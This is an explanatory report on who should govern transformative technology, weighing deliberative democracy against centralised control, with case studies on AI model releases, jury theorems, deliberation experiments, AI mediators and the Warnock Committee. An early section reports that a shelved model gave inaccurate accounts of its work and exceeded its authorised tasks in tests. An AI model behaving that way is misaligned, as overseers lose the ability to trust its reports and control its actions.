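# Democratic deliberation or central control: who should govern transformative technology

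## The question and the two kinds of arrangement

Transformative technology is technology that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nuclear energy and biotechnology are the usual precedents, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main case today. People disagree about how fast to build such technology, who should have it and which risks are worth running, but somebody has to decide. There are two broad answers to who that should be. One gives the decision to institutions in which the people affected, or their representatives, argue openly, challenge one another and look for terms most of them can accept. The other gives it to a single authority, which could be a government's executive branch, a single project or a company.

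### One decision, taken four ways

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had been due to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The answer to whether such a model should be released depends partly on who gets to decide.

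At a company, the head decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to proceed and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and the rules specify that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting these rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the Astra decision may have taken a somewhat different path.

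A state executive had made a comparable decision about another company's models three months earlier. On 12 June 2026, days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Lutnick cited national security powers and demanded that the company cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the demand the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and noted Anthropic's statement that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,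 reported that access returned about two weeks later.

A legislature would write a general rule in advance, after hearings, amendments and a public vote, and leave agencies and courts to apply it, rather than vote on a single model. California and the European Union have taken this approach. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the California statute and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The company still makes the release decision, but under duties set by others.

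The last and least familiar route is a mini-public, a body of citizens selected by lot to resemble the population, who receive briefings, deliberate, and then recommend or decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the process works. Someone first writes a remit, the question that the body must answer, and names the population it stands for. An outside organisation with experience of such processes usually runs it. For Astra, the remit might ask whether to release the model and on what conditions. Members would hear from and question OpenAI's testers, outside evaluators and prospective users, then decide. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes large in-person events of this sort as costly and slow to organise, and the delay would be a burden for a company with a finished model.

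### Two ends of a scale

In this report, centralised control means an arrangement in which one person, body or company can take the main decisions without the agreement of others. Deliberative democratic institutions are bodies and procedures through which those affected, or their representatives, exchange reasons in the open and decide, such as legislatures, public inquiries and citizens' assemblies. Most real arrangements lie between the two. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model without anyone's prior agreement, but the board can reverse the decision afterwards. However, the board is part of the same company, so its oversight does little to give the public a say.

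Ovadya and colleagues propose a way to mark positions on part of the scale. They start with a "unilateral authority", an entity that can make decisions in some domain without meaningful checks, and measure how much of its power it has handed over. Their running example is a set of rules on using AI for persuasion.

- At level 0 the authority writes the rules alone.
- At level 1 it consults a democratic process when it feels like it, on a question of its own choosing, and interprets the answer as it likes.
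- At level 2 the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure that it laid down in advance.
- At level 3 the veto disappears, though the rules must still be feasible.
- At level 4 the authority commits itself beforehand to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs.
- At level 5 a system of checks and balances also controls when and how such processes happen.

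An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that puts the release of new models at level 2 and the document that guides its models' behaviour at level 4. They also warn against moving up the levels too fast, because if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits everyone to a bad decision.

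The scale covers only cases where the authority at the top gives power away voluntarily. A parliament's power over a company does not depend on the company choosing to grant it. Formal rules also don't always show who holds power. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). No settled federal framework supported the request, but OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

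### Three things that are easy to confuse

People who argue about "centralisation" often conflate how many people decide, how many rival centres of power there are, and whether the deciders exchange reasons. Each of these can vary independently of the others.

| Arrangement | How many decide | Rival centres of power | Exchange of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single company or project | A handful | None, if it has no competitors | As much as its head wants |
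| Several competing companies | A handful in each | Several | Little between firms, and mostly private |
| A plebiscite under a sole ruler | Millions | None | Little |
| A mini-public with binding powers | Dozens or hundreds | Depends on who set it up and who can challenge it | The core of the procedure |
| An elected legislature | Hundreds | Opposition parties, courts, the press | Public, alongside bargaining and party discipline |

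A mini-public is small, so most of the population never takes part. It can still be democratic, because a lottery gives people a comparable chance of a seat and each member counts equally once there. Ovadya and colleagues use a definition of democracy based on this kind of equality among participants at an essential stage of the decision.

Conversely, a market of several AI companies disperses power, since no firm can settle the direction of the technology alone, but it gives people outside the firms no equal say. Customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, and people who bear the risks but buy nothing have none. Rivalry can also lead one firm to change its decisions in response to another's, without either having persuaded the other or the public. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its own safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous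 system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Wide access to a technology is separate from the question of who governs it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that AI companies use "democratisation" to mean at least four things: spreading the use of AI, spreading its development, spreading its profits, and opening up its governance. The fourth can conflict with the others. If the public has a real say and prefers to restrict a dangerous system, democratic governance reduces access. A company that lets anyone download its model may have made that decision without involving anyone outside the company.

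### Facts, values and interests

The people who disagree about a technology may be disagreeing about quite different things. The Fable 5 dispute contained three.

One dispute was about facts. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safety restrictions, and the company said it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal one, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Competent testers with access to the model could have narrowed that disagreement. Another dispute was about values, which testing can't settle: how much risk of a serious cyberattack justifies withholding a useful tool, and whether to withhold it from foreigners in particular. Interests were also at stake. Anthropic stood to lose revenue, its foreign employees lost access to models made by their own employer, and competitors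 stood to gain.

An institution may be good at one of these and poor at another. Expert panels suit factual questions but have no special standing on values. Bargaining suits interests, because parties can trade one gain for another, but it cannot settle a factual question such as whether a jailbreak works. Majority voting registers how many people hold a preference but can miss how badly a decision hurts a few of them. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that when technology companies poll their users, a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group may never win majority recognition, even if everybody shares the interest under threat.

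Real disputes usually mix technical questions with value judgements, and a value judgement can look like a technical finding. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Engineers can estimate whether a model might cause that much harm, but setting the threshold at thousands of people rather than hundreds is a moral choice. So was setting the "bar" that Astra failed to reach. Tests can measure how often a model oversteps its instructions, but someone has to decide how often is too often. Parties with something to lose also have a strong reason to present their interests as facts.

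### Reasons or challenges

Some theories of democracy stress the competition among leaders for votes and others the pressure of organised groups, as Summerfield and colleagues note. Deliberative democrats stress the exchange of reasons before a decision. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this idea its most ambitious form in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He argued that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion, where people are swayed by arguments rather than threats or rank. In his account, discussion starts in the press, associations and social movements, and parliaments and courts turn some of what emerges into law.

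Joshua Cohen, an American philosopher, described the ideal procedure in more detail in his essay "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989). Participants are free and equal, give reasons for their proposals, and look for reasons that all of them can accept. If they fail to agree, they vote. By then each side has had to justify its position to the other, which a simple count of preferences does not require.

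In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson start from the view that moral disagreement will probably persist. They argue that citizens owe one another reasons that anyone seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Where disagreement remains, each side should choose the justification that rejects the least of what the other believes, and both should treat the outcome as provisional. By this standard, the June order looks poor whether or not the government's worry is justified, because a company cannot answer reasons it has not been given in detail.

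Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks the search for rational consensus is a mistake. In her view, every consensus excludes someone, and presenting it as rational hides that exclusion and the power behind it. She sees conflict between values as permanent and thinks democratic institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over what to do but accept each other's right to keep fighting. Cohen and Suzor apply her objection to the consultations that AI companies run, where the company picks the question and can leave out whatever threatens its business.

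The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit bases his case for contestation on a theory of freedom. He argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if the other person is kind and never uses that power. Elections alone do not solve this, since a majority can also dominate. Citizens also need permanent ways to challenge decisions that ignore their interests, such as courts and ombudsmen. On this view, OpenAI may have been right to shelve Astra, but the public's position would still be unsatisfactory, because the company could have decided the other way and most of those at risk could not have stopped it.

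The two camps are closer in practice than in theory. Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside deliberation, and they say it requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that there are sources of information the decision-maker does not control. They also concede that organising takes money and time, which is a weakness because the groups best placed to challenge a decision may not be those it hurts most. A right to challenge a decision also leaves open what to do instead.

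### What an arrangement has to do

The comparison between the two kinds of arrangement uses six tests. The test of knowledge is whether an arrangement gathers what different people know, including people the decision-makers would not think to ask. Compromise means finding terms that opponents can accept when their values conflict. Error correction means detecting a wrong decision and changing it before the harm becomes permanent. Accountability means that power-holders must explain their acts to others who can judge and sanction them.

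Legitimacy can mean a right to decide (the normative sense) or people's acceptance that a decision was rightfully made (the empirical sense). Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because people can accept a ruler who has no right to decide. Speed is the ability to act while action still helps. Veto points, which are people or bodies whose refusal alone can block a decision, reduce speed.

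These tests conflict. The Commerce Department did well on speed, getting two models switched off within hours. Brad Carson, who heads a political committee that campaigns for AI safety, accepted that governments may recall dangerous AI models but still described the approach to Gold as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Advocates of rule by experts give most weight to knowledge and speed. How far to follow them depends a good deal on whether it seems more likely that nobody will stop a dangerous model in time, or that an authority will stop or permit the wrong one and cannot be made to reconsider.

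## How groups pool knowledge and change their minds

An expert usually knows more than an ordinary person, which is part of the case for leaving a decision to experts or to a chief executive who listens to them. But a large group of ordinary people may together know more than the experts, because a group can be right more often than any of its members. Mathematicians have worked out some of the conditions under which this happens. Psychologists and political scientists have studied what groups do with their knowledge once the members start talking, and their results are less favorable to groups.

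### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first jury theorem. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

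If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. This rises to 75% with 11 voters and 98% with 101. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased slightly towards the truth, so the majority is less likely to be wrong when there are more of them. Even 10,001 people who are each right only 51% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

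The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. It therefore suits questions of fact, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value also have correct answers.

The independence condition causes more trouble. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but people who have never met may still have read the same newspaper or learned the same way of thinking at university. If a common source misleads one of them, it probably misleads the others. Suppose that half the time all the voters follow one shared signal, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge for themselves. A majority of the 101 voters is then right (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.98) of the time, which is 79%. Adding more voters can never raise this above 80%.

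| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, but all follow one signal half the time | Each right 40% of the time, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 2% |

The last column shows the theorem in reverse. If people are more often wrong than right on a question, a bigger group makes the wrong answer nearly certain.

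One way to rescue the theorem is to hold the shared evidence fixed and look only at how voters differ in handling it. This makes the independence assumption plausible again, but not the competence assumption. In a trial where a witness lies convincingly, for example, most jurors will reach the wrong verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible in favor of the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable than smaller ones.

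None of this favours large groups over experts as such. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach 97% together, almost the same as 101 citizens who are each right 60% of the time. A single such expert does worse than the 101 citizens if the citizens judge independently, but better if they follow a shared signal half the time. Experts also share sources. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the same company and review the same test results, so their judgements could amount to little more than one independent opinion, even if each member is excellent.

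### Diversity and ability

Many questions call for an estimate rather than a choice between two options. Scott Page, an American social scientist, has popularised an identity that covers the case where a group takes the average of its members' guesses:

collective squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Here diversity means the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the group's own average. Suppose three people guess how many times in 100 test runs a model will overstep its instructions, and the true number is 20. They guess 10, 25 and 40. Their average is 25, which is off by 5, so the collective squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The squared distances from the group's average are 225, 0 and 225, so the diversity is 150. The collective squared error equals the average individual squared error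 minus the diversity (175 − 150 = 25).

The group did exactly as well as its best member, whom nobody could have picked out beforehand. Since diversity is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors. But more diversity doesn't by itself make a group more accurate, because changing one guess changes both that average and the diversity. If the third person had guessed 70 instead of 40, diversity would have risen from 150 to 650, and the group's squared error from 25 to 225. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the general point that ability and diversity don't play symmetrical roles in the identity. Differences help when they put people's errors on opposite sides of the truth.

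Lu Hong and Page made a bolder claim in 2004, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". They offered a theorem and a simulation in which a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best ones. A problem-solver in their model is a rule that takes one solution and returns one at least as good. The solvers in a group take turns until none can improve on the result.

An example from Romaniega gives some support to the idea that a team needs people who get stuck in different places. There are four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Anna can improve a to b and c to d, Ben can only improve b to c, and Carla can only improve a to b. (The original uses functions instead of named people.) Averaged over all four starting points, Anna scores highest, with 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But a team of Anna's clones still gets stuck at b, while Anna and Ben together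 reach d from any starting point. Even Ben and Carla, the two weaker solvers, average 0.81 as a pair, which is better than any number of Annas.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem adds almost nothing to this. Hong and Page's original version was false because it omitted a necessary condition, that no two solutions have equal value. Thompson wrote that the corrected theorem is close to a restatement of its own assumptions, which guarantee that the best solver working alone sometimes fails and that all the solvers working together never do. The proof then sets up the groups so that the "random" one contains every kind of solver and the "best" one contains only copies of a single solver.

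Thompson explained the trick with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Fifty rolls pick the random group, which will almost certainly include all six. The other group is the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls, which will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one. The random group wins, but it includes the best solver plus the other five, and employers and governments can't fill a group with copies of one applicant.

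In Hong and Page's simulation, 6,840 rules searched 2,000 points for the highest value, and ten rules drawn at random did better than the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result, but the groups she assembled to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the advantage came from randomness, a familiar effect in algorithm design. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the result and that Thompson's objection depends on a poor conception of diversity.

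Thompson seems right about the theorem, so it can't serve as mathematical proof that a random group of citizens will outperform a panel of experts. The four-solution example still offers an insight, but whether it applies to politics depends on the model's assumptions that all the solvers agree about which solutions are better and that none of them ever makes a solution worse.

### Landemore's argument and the ignorant voter

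The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy partly on Hong and Page's work, most fully in *Democratic Reason* (2012). She argues that a government can't foresee which problems it will face, so it can't know whose experience will matter. The safest course is to include everybody or, where everybody can't deliberate together, a random sample. Deliberation then uses people's differences to find and improve options, and a majority vote chooses among them.

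A panel of engineers, for instance, might know how often a model gives wrong medical advice, while nurses know whether a tired colleague on a night shift would notice. Romaniega objects that Landemore leaves out several of the theorem's conditions, and that the theorem, properly applied, would support giving more power to more able people. That is a fair objection to using the theorem. The point about not knowing whose experience will matter doesn't depend on the theorem, but without it, the point is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

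Even if many voters know very little, the majority may still choose correctly. Imagine 10,000 voters, of whom 500 know the right answer and 9,500 toss a coin. The coin-tossers' votes roughly cancel out, so the 500 decide the result and the majority is almost always right. But if the 9,500 lean slightly the wrong way and are right only 46% of the time, the expected number of correct votes drops to 4,870, and the majority is almost always wrong.

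The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that real voters are in the second situation. He compared how the American public and professional economists answered the same survey about the economy. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreigners, more pessimistic, and more inclined to see anything that saves labour as a threat to jobs. Differences in income and job security did not explain the gap. Caplan argued that because a single vote almost never decides an election, voters lose nothing by holding comforting but false beliefs. The philosopher Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argued that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, and he took seriously the idea of epistocracy, which would give more political power to those who know more.

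Caplan's comparison treats the economists as right, but economists share a training, and a common influence like that makes a crowd of experts less wise than its size suggests. His explanation also suggests a remedy. If voters stay ignorant because one vote in millions is so unlikely to change the result, then a member of a body of a hundred, with time set aside to learn and a real chance of changing the result, has a much better reason to think. A smaller body would still start with any bias that all its members share, but researchers can test whether discussion reduces such a bias or makes it worse.

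### What groups do with what they know

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used a task called a hidden profile to test how well groups pool information. They split the facts among the members so that each person's share points to a wrong option, while all the facts together point to the right one. The group can succeed only if members tell one another what they alone know.

Groups mostly fail to pool what their members know. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, in which members had to share facts that only some of them held to find the right answer. Groups spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone already had than on facts held by one person. They were also about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

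A recent experiment suggests that groups choose badly not only because members fail to share facts, but also because they misjudge the facts they do share. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had groups of five strangers spend ten minutes in a text chat choosing one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was clearly the best city when all the facts were combined, but each member's own briefing made Myloria look better. Of the 70 groups that had no help, 31% chose Eldoron. When the researchers scored the cities using only the facts each group had mentioned, Eldoron came out best in 60% of the groups. So at least 29% of the groups had mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron and still picked another city. Facts about Myloria, everyone's starting favourite, were much more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about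 Eldoron were. Participants generally thought they had done well.

Political questions usually have no agreed correct answer, so researchers measure how opinions change. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado. They formed five groups from Boulder, a liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened out people who didn't fit their city's politics. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples for about fifteen minutes each. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after.

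After the discussion, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened. This is group polarisation, and the hidden-profile results help explain it. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people think of support the same side, people hear them repeated, and agreement makes everyone more confident.

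A much larger experiment had the opposite result. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll. In it, a random sample answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts and then privately answers the survey again. In September 2019 he and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. A control group of more than 800 answered the same questions without attending.

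Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that the Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and felt warmer towards each other. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply for legal status fell from about four in five to two in five. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from about three in five to one in five. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

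### Why some discussions go better than others

Random selection is the most visible difference between the two experiments. The Colorado researchers deliberately grouped like-minded people, whereas a random sample of the country exposes people to arguments they wouldn't have thought of. Random selection also keeps organised groups from filling the seats, although people can still decline the invitation.

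The hidden-profile studies showed that groups dwell on information everyone already has. Balanced briefing makes this habit less damaging by giving everyone the best arguments on each side. Moderators can then draw out quiet participants, who may be the only ones who know something important. Participants in deliberative polls also don't have to reach a group verdict, so nobody has to give way for the sake of agreement.

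It is hard to tell how much each of these contributes, because the Texas event had all of them, plus experts and several days, and Colorado had none. A Finnish experiment with about 200 people partly separates them. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had some participants discuss immigration only with people who shared their view, but gave them briefing material, trained moderators and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not polarise, and those that started out against immigration became more tolerant of it. Good procedure seems able to make up for at least some of a group's lack of varied views.

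The same features give power to whoever organises the event. A slanted briefing is a shared signal, so even careful participants who rely on it can all make the same mistake. A change of opinion also doesn't show that the new opinion is better. The Texas voters became less divided, which many people would welcome, but the experiment could not test whether they were now right about immigration. The Colorado study likewise could not show that its participants had become wrong. The best reasons to trust such a process are that participants learned relevant facts and heard the strongest opposing case.

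### Machines as mediators

Good deliberation is slow and hard to do at scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American doctors, patients and officials rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys after objections that the old ones treated some groups unfairly. The consultation took 20 years and produced a formula with ten variables that doctors and patients widely praised. Fishkin describes a wider trilemma, in which it is hard to combine mass participation, equality among participants and careful discussion. Elections allow mass participation without careful discussion, which deliberative polls achieve by limiting the number of participants.

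Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to ease this with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. It consists of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Participants see the winning statement or the top few, write criticisms, and get a revised version to vote on.

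Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after AI-mediated discussion, but not after discussion without a mediator. The AI weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers in the first round, but tended to overweight the minority after receiving participants' criticisms.

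A 56% preference is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, because the machine needs seconds where human mediators needed several minutes. They also repeated the finding with a representative British sample. But they trained the system to produce statements that people would endorse, so high endorsement shows that the training worked. The statements could still be unwise or have little content.

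*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's 2025 argument that a machine built to maximise agreement rests on a misreading of Habermas, its namesake, who never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández added that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each embed a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism and note that a different voting rule could deliberately amplify minority voices, though somebody would have to decide whether to adopt one.

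Later experiments put language models into live conversations and used tasks with a right answer. In the city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues gave 70 other groups a model as facilitator. It posted a message every 90 seconds, often prompting quiet members by name to share what they knew. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help, and the groups with a facilitator brought up about three more facts on average. Yet only 23% of them chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

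*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result. In the study, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for an academic job. Some groups had an LLM facilitator that followed the chat and spoke only when it rated an intervention as useful enough. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against a consensus that was forming too fast. Its only information about the candidates came from what people wrote. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

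The better timing may explain the difference, but so may the task. In the city experiment everyone started out leaning towards the same wrong answer, whereas in the hiring experiment each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so there was no shared mistake to overcome. Success also required all three members to vote for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were far more likely to vote unanimously. Groups with private assistants did not reveal significantly more of what only one member knew. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people to agree. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their method would help where no correct answer exists, as in much of politics.

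Participants can't easily tell whether a facilitator is helping. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities, and people felt about as satisfied and as heard with an LLM facilitator as without one. Organisers who judge a process by its feedback forms could easily make the wrong decision about whether to keep it.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. However fast the mediator is, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and few have time to do this on many questions.

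In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) have no objection in principle to a model that accurately summarises thousands of replies to a public consultation, since an overworked official would otherwise do the job. They object to letting models merge citizens' views into a decision or stand in for the citizens. A model trained on what someone thinks today treats that opinion as fixed, but part of the value of deliberation is that people meet their opponents, see the question from the other side and sometimes change their minds, which a model cannot do for them. They also suspect that statements which win broad approval in a low-stakes experiment may do so because they are vague enough to hide the disagreement.

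Supporters of delegation argue, reasonably, that most people lack the time to deliberate and otherwise wouldn't do it at all, but this doesn't answer the worry about knowledge. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models summarise common points well but tend to miss rare, important ones, such as the single good idea in a consultation or a warning from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm. Human groups make the same mistake in hidden-profile tasks, but human summarisers at least tend to make different errors from one another. If a whole country relied on one model for its summaries, everyone would get the same omissions, and adding more citizens would do little to correct them.

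## How compromise is reached when people disagree about values

In the early 1980s, British supporters and opponents of research on human embryos agreed about most of the biology. Both accepted that a week-old embryo is alive, has no nerves, and can become a child only if it implants in a womb. Opponents thought its potential to become a child gave it a right to life. Many supporters thought it deserved some respect, though less than a person. More experiments could not have settled this disagreement.

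Learning more can still narrow such a disagreement, because some objections rest on mistakes. All 16 members of the British government committee that examined the issue found that their feelings changed as they studied the evidence, but they remained divided at the end. In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), they argued that even a complete tally of benefits and harms would not settle whether a procedure was acceptable in itself. People who have to live under one law then need another way to agree on its terms.

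### Splitting, lines, trades and time limits

Negotiators can split an issue so that deadlock over one part doesn't hold up the rest. People who will never agree about abortion may still agree about how clinics should store frozen embryos. Negotiators can also allow an activity up to some limit and ban it beyond that. A useful limit is easy to check and leaves each side with enough of what it cares about.

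Trading across issues works when the two sides care most about different things. Suppose a city and a university disagree about a laboratory's safety rules and its location. Each divides ten points between the issues by importance. The city gives eight to safety and two to location, and the university does the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets five points. If the city decides the safety rules and the university decides the location, each gets eight.

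Trades work badly when people are asked to give up something they regard as sacred. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about hypothetical peace deals that required such a concession. Adding money to the deal made people with absolute views angrier. They were less hostile when the other side also gave up something it regarded as sacred. An opponent of embryo research might react the same way to an offer of more hospital funding in return for allowing it.

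Time limits and review clauses reduce what the losing side gives up, since it gets another chance on a known date. France's 1994 bioethics law, for example, called for a review after five years. The drawback is that nobody can rely on the settlement for long.

### The Warnock Committee

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. The technique also gave scientists access to living human embryos, and no British law governed their use. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee considered evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and 695 submissions from the public, but never published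 this material or explained how it influenced the committee's conclusions.

The committee's remit excluded abortion and contraception, which removed the most entrenched dispute. The members then separated infertility treatment from research. They declined to say when life or personhood begins, because they thought such questions looked factual but mixed facts with moral judgements. Instead, they asked how it is right to treat an embryo.

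People disagreed about the moral status of an embryo. Some who gave evidence saw it as equal to a child, so they thought research on it was wrong whatever diseases it might cure. Others saw only a collection of cells. The more common view among supporters of the research lay in between. Philosophers now call this view gradualism, which *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes as the view that an embryo gains moral status as it develops. Gradualism makes a time limit on research reasonable in principle, but it doesn't determine what that limit should be.

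Medical bodies and other groups had proposed several:

| Proposed limit | What happens then | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The last day before the primitive streak usually forms | British Medical Association |
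| Day 17 | Early development of the nervous system begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Days 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | The neural tube begins to close | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee set the limit at 14 days. At about day 15 a heap of cells called the primitive streak appears. This is the last stage at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so before then it isn't settled whether the embryo will become one individual or two. The committee admitted that development is continuous and that biology alone doesn't single out any stage, but it wanted a precise rule because people were anxious and needed to know there was a limit.

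Setting the limit as a number of days also made the rule enforceable. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records, whereas experts might disagree about whether an embryo has begun to feel.

Three members rejected all research on embryos. Another four would have allowed it only on "spare" embryos left over from IVF, because they thought it inconsistent to give embryos a special status and then create some purely to experiment on. The other nine would also have allowed embryos to be created for research. The committee therefore adopted the most permissive of the three positions rather than the middle one, by a majority of nine to seven, subject to the same 14-day limit and licences.

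### From the report to the law

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran MP, that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority that followed the Warnock limits, and scientists and patients began to campaign for research.

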